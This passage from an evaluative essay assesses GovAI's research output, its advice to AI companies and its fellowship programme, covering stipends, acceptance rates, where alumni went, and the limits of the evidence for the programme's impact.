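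Advice to companies is the hardest to check. GovAI says that it gave some AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, but it doesn't say which companies, what it told them or what they changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its private advice is as critical as its published work on the subject. In that work, three researchers wrote a rubric for grading the frameworks in 2024, and in 2025 Sophie Williams and colleagues raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a riskier model.

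The companies still lack agreed standards. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), a job advertisement from July, suggests founding an organisation to write "proto-standards" on questions such as how hard it should be to get around a model's safeguards. It calls the lack of such documents "a significant blocker to progress in AI governance". GovAI planned for its 2026 research to help companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU, and to expand into military uses of AI and the automation of AI research.

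### How much of this the grants paid for

Hardly any of the grants name a research topic, so the best guide to how much of GovAI's research Open Philanthropy paid for is the share of GovAI's budget that came from Open Philanthropy. But most of the publications aren't GovAI's work alone. The 2024 list has more than 60 items that GovAI's researchers "authored or contributed to", so a whole report and a few paragraphs in someone else's report each count as one item.

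The computing-power paper has 19 authors, of whom four gave GovAI as an affiliation and five gave OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy's money supported only part of the work. GovAI doesn't accept company donations, but company employees contributed time and ideas to this paper on how governments might regulate companies like theirs. Their involvement doesn't make the paper wrong, and its authors state that they don't speak for their employers. The legal trial had six authors and its own funding from two law firms and two law schools. OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI provided free access to their tools. GovAI's main contribution was presumably Manning's time.

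Righetti's report is the easiest to credit to GovAI's budget, since he is its only author and wrote it as a GovAI employee. But it draws on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and another nonprofit built the online version of the model. Righetti had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team before joining GovAI, and he might have written something similar there or at another group Open Philanthropy funded.

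The funding's effect on policy advice is even harder to measure. Someone else could have filled Anderljung's place in Brussels, and the UK institute could have developed safety cases with other researchers. The funding may still have made a large difference by keeping experienced people available when officials needed them. Measuring that would require asking those officials what advice they used and whom they would otherwise have consulted.

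## The fellowships and where the fellows went

GovAI also trains people to work on AI governance, mainly through its Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month, full-time programme. Open Philanthropy's field-building grants were partly for this kind of training. The fellowship suits people starting out as well as experienced professionals from neighbouring fields, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Fellows in early 2026 included a diplomat and a university lecturer.

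### What fellows and scholars do

A fellow carries out a research project under a supervisor from GovAI's team or network. In the Washington version, described in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend the first two weeks exploring AI policy, then agree on a proposal with their supervisor, whom they meet every week. The result may be a journal article, a report for policymakers or a blog post. Fellows also question experts, attend workshops and comment on each other's unfinished work. GovAI encourages them to talk to its staff and contacts about what to do next. These contacts seem to be a large part of the benefit, since alumni told GovAI in 2024 that their wider network had helped their later careers a lot.

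The Washington fellowship pays $21,000 (equivalent to $84,000 a year) plus travel support. Applicants must already have the right to work in the United States. In London, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered £12,000 (equivalent to £48,000 a year), also with travel support.

A Research Scholar stays for a year and has more freedom. According to GovAI, scholars can do research, advise policymakers or start their own projects, and some spend part of the year seconded to a public body. GovAI had 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. The post can lead to a longer job at GovAI. John Halstead, for example, was a Research Scholar, then a Research Fellow, and is now Director of Research.

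### Growth and selection

The number of fellows has roughly quadrupled since 2023, but applications have grown much faster. The table's 2023 figure for fellows is calculated from GovAI's statement that the 2024 intake was 50% larger.

| Year | Fellows | Applications | Rough acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 24 | 670 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 0.45% |
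| 2026 | more than 100 | nearly 20,000 | 0.5% |

The rates are approximate because people often apply in one year and start in the next. GovAI's 2025 report also gives the number of fellows that year as 74 in the director's introduction but 81 in the section on training. The 81 fits GovAI's other numbers better. Growth from 36 to 81 is exactly the 125% increase GovAI reports, and the 100 fellows it expected in 2026 would be "nearly" 25% more than 81, but 35% more than 74.

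GovAI sees the fourteen-fold jump in applications in 2024 as a sign of growing interest in the field, and noticed more mid- and late-career applicants. Interest in AI did grow quickly, but such a large increase in one year probably had other causes too, such as wider advertising or an easier application form.

Candidates for the Washington fellowship send a written application, and those who pass the first screening take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes. The next stage is a paid work test, followed by an interview and reference checks. GovAI has no strict degree requirements and accepts applications from undergraduates.

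If GovAI paid the stipends above in 2025, it spent about $1.3 million on the 81 fellows, roughly a tenth of its expenses that year, not counting the staff who select and support them. The February 2025 field-building grant would have covered only about a third of that $1.3 million, so general support or other donors must have paid for much of the programme.

### Washington and careers outside research

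GovAI (2026) reports that its first Washington cohort, in autumn 2025, had 13 fellows and its second, in summer 2026, had 17. It now plans two cohorts a year of about 20 people each. GovAI stresses that the programme is bipartisan, which matters because a think tank associated with one party can lose its access in Washington after an election.

People who already work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank can instead take a free 12-week course that takes about five hours a week. Three cohorts have finished it, and a fourth will finish in December 2026. A remote policy course of the same length had 16 graduates in 2025, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it.

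In 2026 GovAI added an Applied Track in London for people who want to work in areas such as communications, operations or fundraising. These fellows do practical projects proposed by GovAI or its partners. Past proposals have come from the UK AI Security Institute and from two of GovAI's funders, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, GovAI's main funder, can therefore get help from fellows whose stipends it partly pays. The benefit to a funder of that size is small, but a fellow who hopes to work in grantmaking gets a useful introduction.

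The Entrepreneur-in-Residence post, which GovAI advertised in July 2026, is for people who want to start an organisation. It comes with a year's salary, typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London, and about $150,000 in seed money from other funders. GovAI takes no stake in the new organisation, and a resident may decide not to launch one. GovAI can also help a new nonprofit find a fiscal sponsor, which GovAI itself needed until 2024. One organisation it suggests starting would place AI experts in governments outside the United States. The post is too new to have produced results.

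### Where alumni went

GovAI names some of the employers that its fellows and scholars joined but doesn't publish how many people went to each.

| Type of employer | Fellows of 2024 | Fellows of 2025 | Scholars who left in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office; UK AI Security Institute |
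| Think tanks and other nonprofits | RAND; Future of Life Institute; French Center for AI Safety | Foundation for American Innovation; Institute for Law and AI; Safe AI Forum | Demos; Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Companies and industry bodies | Google DeepMind; Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind; Anthropic; Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind; Microsoft |

By November 2026 GovAI had a longer list of places where alumni "have held roles", including the US Senate, the Department of War, the Heritage Foundation and OpenAI. This list is weaker evidence than the table because it has no dates and may include jobs that people held before they came to GovAI. Calvin Duff, for example, had already spent a decade in the British Foreign Office when he began his fellowship in early 2026.

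After GovAI, Duff became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Jamie Bernardi, lead author of GovAI's paper on societal adaptation, had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI, before his GovAI fellowship. IAPS lists him among its 2024 fellows. Both men already had careers before joining GovAI, and both went on to another fellowship rather than straight to a permanent job.

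Claire Dennis now works on AI governance at Microsoft. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, she was a fellow at ERA, another AI training programme, before she became a Research Scholar at GovAI. ERA presents her career as one of its outcomes, and GovAI lists Microsoft among its scholars' destinations in 2025. Both claims are fair, but a funder that added up the two programmes' successes would count her twice.

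The best-known person from GovAI in government is Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to GovAI's *Team* page, she helped to found and lead GovAI and has also worked for OpenAI. She started at GovAI when it was still based at a university, so the grants since December 2021 didn't fund her start there. Amelia Michael was a Research Scholar in 2025, when she compared the costs of data centres, and now studies robotics policy at the Center for Technology and Statecraft. Elizabeth Seger, another former scholar, is a senior policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, though GovAI doesn't date her time there as a scholar.

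Alumni have also founded organisations. The Safe AI Forum holds international dialogues on AI safety and has since employed at least one 2025 fellow. Trajectory Labs, which came out of the Research Scholar programme, builds safety tests for AI companies. It also builds environments for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for success at tasks.

Five of the 36 fellows named in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) went on to work at GovAI. Michela Barbieri, Edward Foley, Hanna Palya and Cheryl Wu were Research Scholars there by late 2026, and Michael Bennett, the lecturer, now helps to run the London fellowships. GovAI's *Michael Bennett* describes a decade in political philosophy, most recently at Nottingham Trent University, and a fellowship project on the political effects of job losses from AI in the UK. Hiring fellows is a sensible way to recruit,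 since three months of work is a better test than an interview, but it adds staff to GovAI rather than to the institutions it wants to help.

### Whether a job at an AI company is a success

GovAI treats jobs at AI companies, like jobs in government, as good outcomes. The reason Garfinkel gave in his introduction to GovAI's report on 2024 is that both governments and AI companies have to make increasingly important decisions while short of staff and expertise. Someone who works on a company's safety framework can influence a model before its release, and in many countries no law yet requires the company to follow that person's recommendations.

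A year later he wrote that expertise was scarce "especially" in government bodies. This weakens the case for counting the two kinds of job equally. AI companies can pay much more than governments and recruit without a charity's help, so a fellow who joins one probably fills a smaller gap. Such a fellow can also have the conflict of interest that the commenter ofer saw in Dafoe's two roles, especially if the fellow later returns to advise on regulation.

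The effect of joining an AI company depends on the job. Someone on a safety team may reduce the risks from the company's models, while someone who makes the models more capable may increase them. Trajectory Labs could do both, because companies can use safety tests to find dangerous behaviour and training environments to improve a model's abilities. GovAI names the companies its alumni joined but not their roles, so outsiders can't tell how many of these moves it should count as successes.

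Companies probably don't employ most alumni. *Where do AI safety fellows go* analysed over 600 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowship programmes and found that most of the fellows still working in AI safety were at nonprofits. This finding combines all nine programmes, so GovAI's share could be different.

### How much difference the fellowship makes

In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, respondents estimated on average that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Gains that large would make three months at GovAI an excellent use of the fellow's time and the donor's money, but the averages may be too high. Alumni who got a good job through the programme were probably more likely to reply, and a few very high estimates could have raised the average. GovAI published neither the number of respondents nor the response rate.

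Even a complete survey would have relied on respondents' guesses about how their careers would have gone without the fellowship. "Impact" also has no agreed unit, so two people who both answered 50% may have meant very different things. Their answers are good evidence that they valued the programme but don't reliably measure its effect.

GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. GovAI doesn't give the number of people behind the figure or define "longer-term", so a one-year post as a Research Scholar may or may not count. GovAI published the figure in March 2026, when even the first cohort of 2025 had finished less than a year earlier, so it must describe the smaller cohorts of 2024 and before. Results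 for the larger London cohorts and the Washington programme may differ.

The LinkedIn analysis is the main check from outside GovAI. Of the 118 GovAI fellows in it, 15 had done another fellowship before GovAI and 12 did one afterwards. Its author thought so many repeat fellowships across the nine programmes seemed inefficient. One commenter disagreed and compared them to students doing several internships before they graduate. The commenter has a point, since three months is a short time to change careers.

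The author also estimated that about 80% of alumni from all nine programmes still worked in AI safety, but called this a rough indication because it relied on AI tools and quick personal judgments. The figure isn't comparable with GovAI's 60%, which covers a narrower field and only longer-term jobs. It may also be too high. The author thought the sample included between a third and a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

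Strict selection makes all these figures hard to interpret. In 2025 GovAI accepted about one in 220 applicants, after testing for the abilities that employers in the field want. Many of those it accepted would probably have found good jobs in AI governance anyway, some through ERA or IAPS. A high placement rate could therefore mean that GovAI trains people well, or only that it chooses them well. Choosing people well has some value, because employers can use the fellowship as a signal, but less than improving their abilities.

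A fairer test would compare fellows with candidates who reached the interview and narrowly missed a place. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the fellowship. GovAI already runs the work tests and interviews, and it recently built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve selection and career support. For this comparison, it would also have to track the careers of the rejected finalists. Some of them would have joined other fellowships, so the results would help funders choose between programmes by showing how much GovAI adds over the alternatives.
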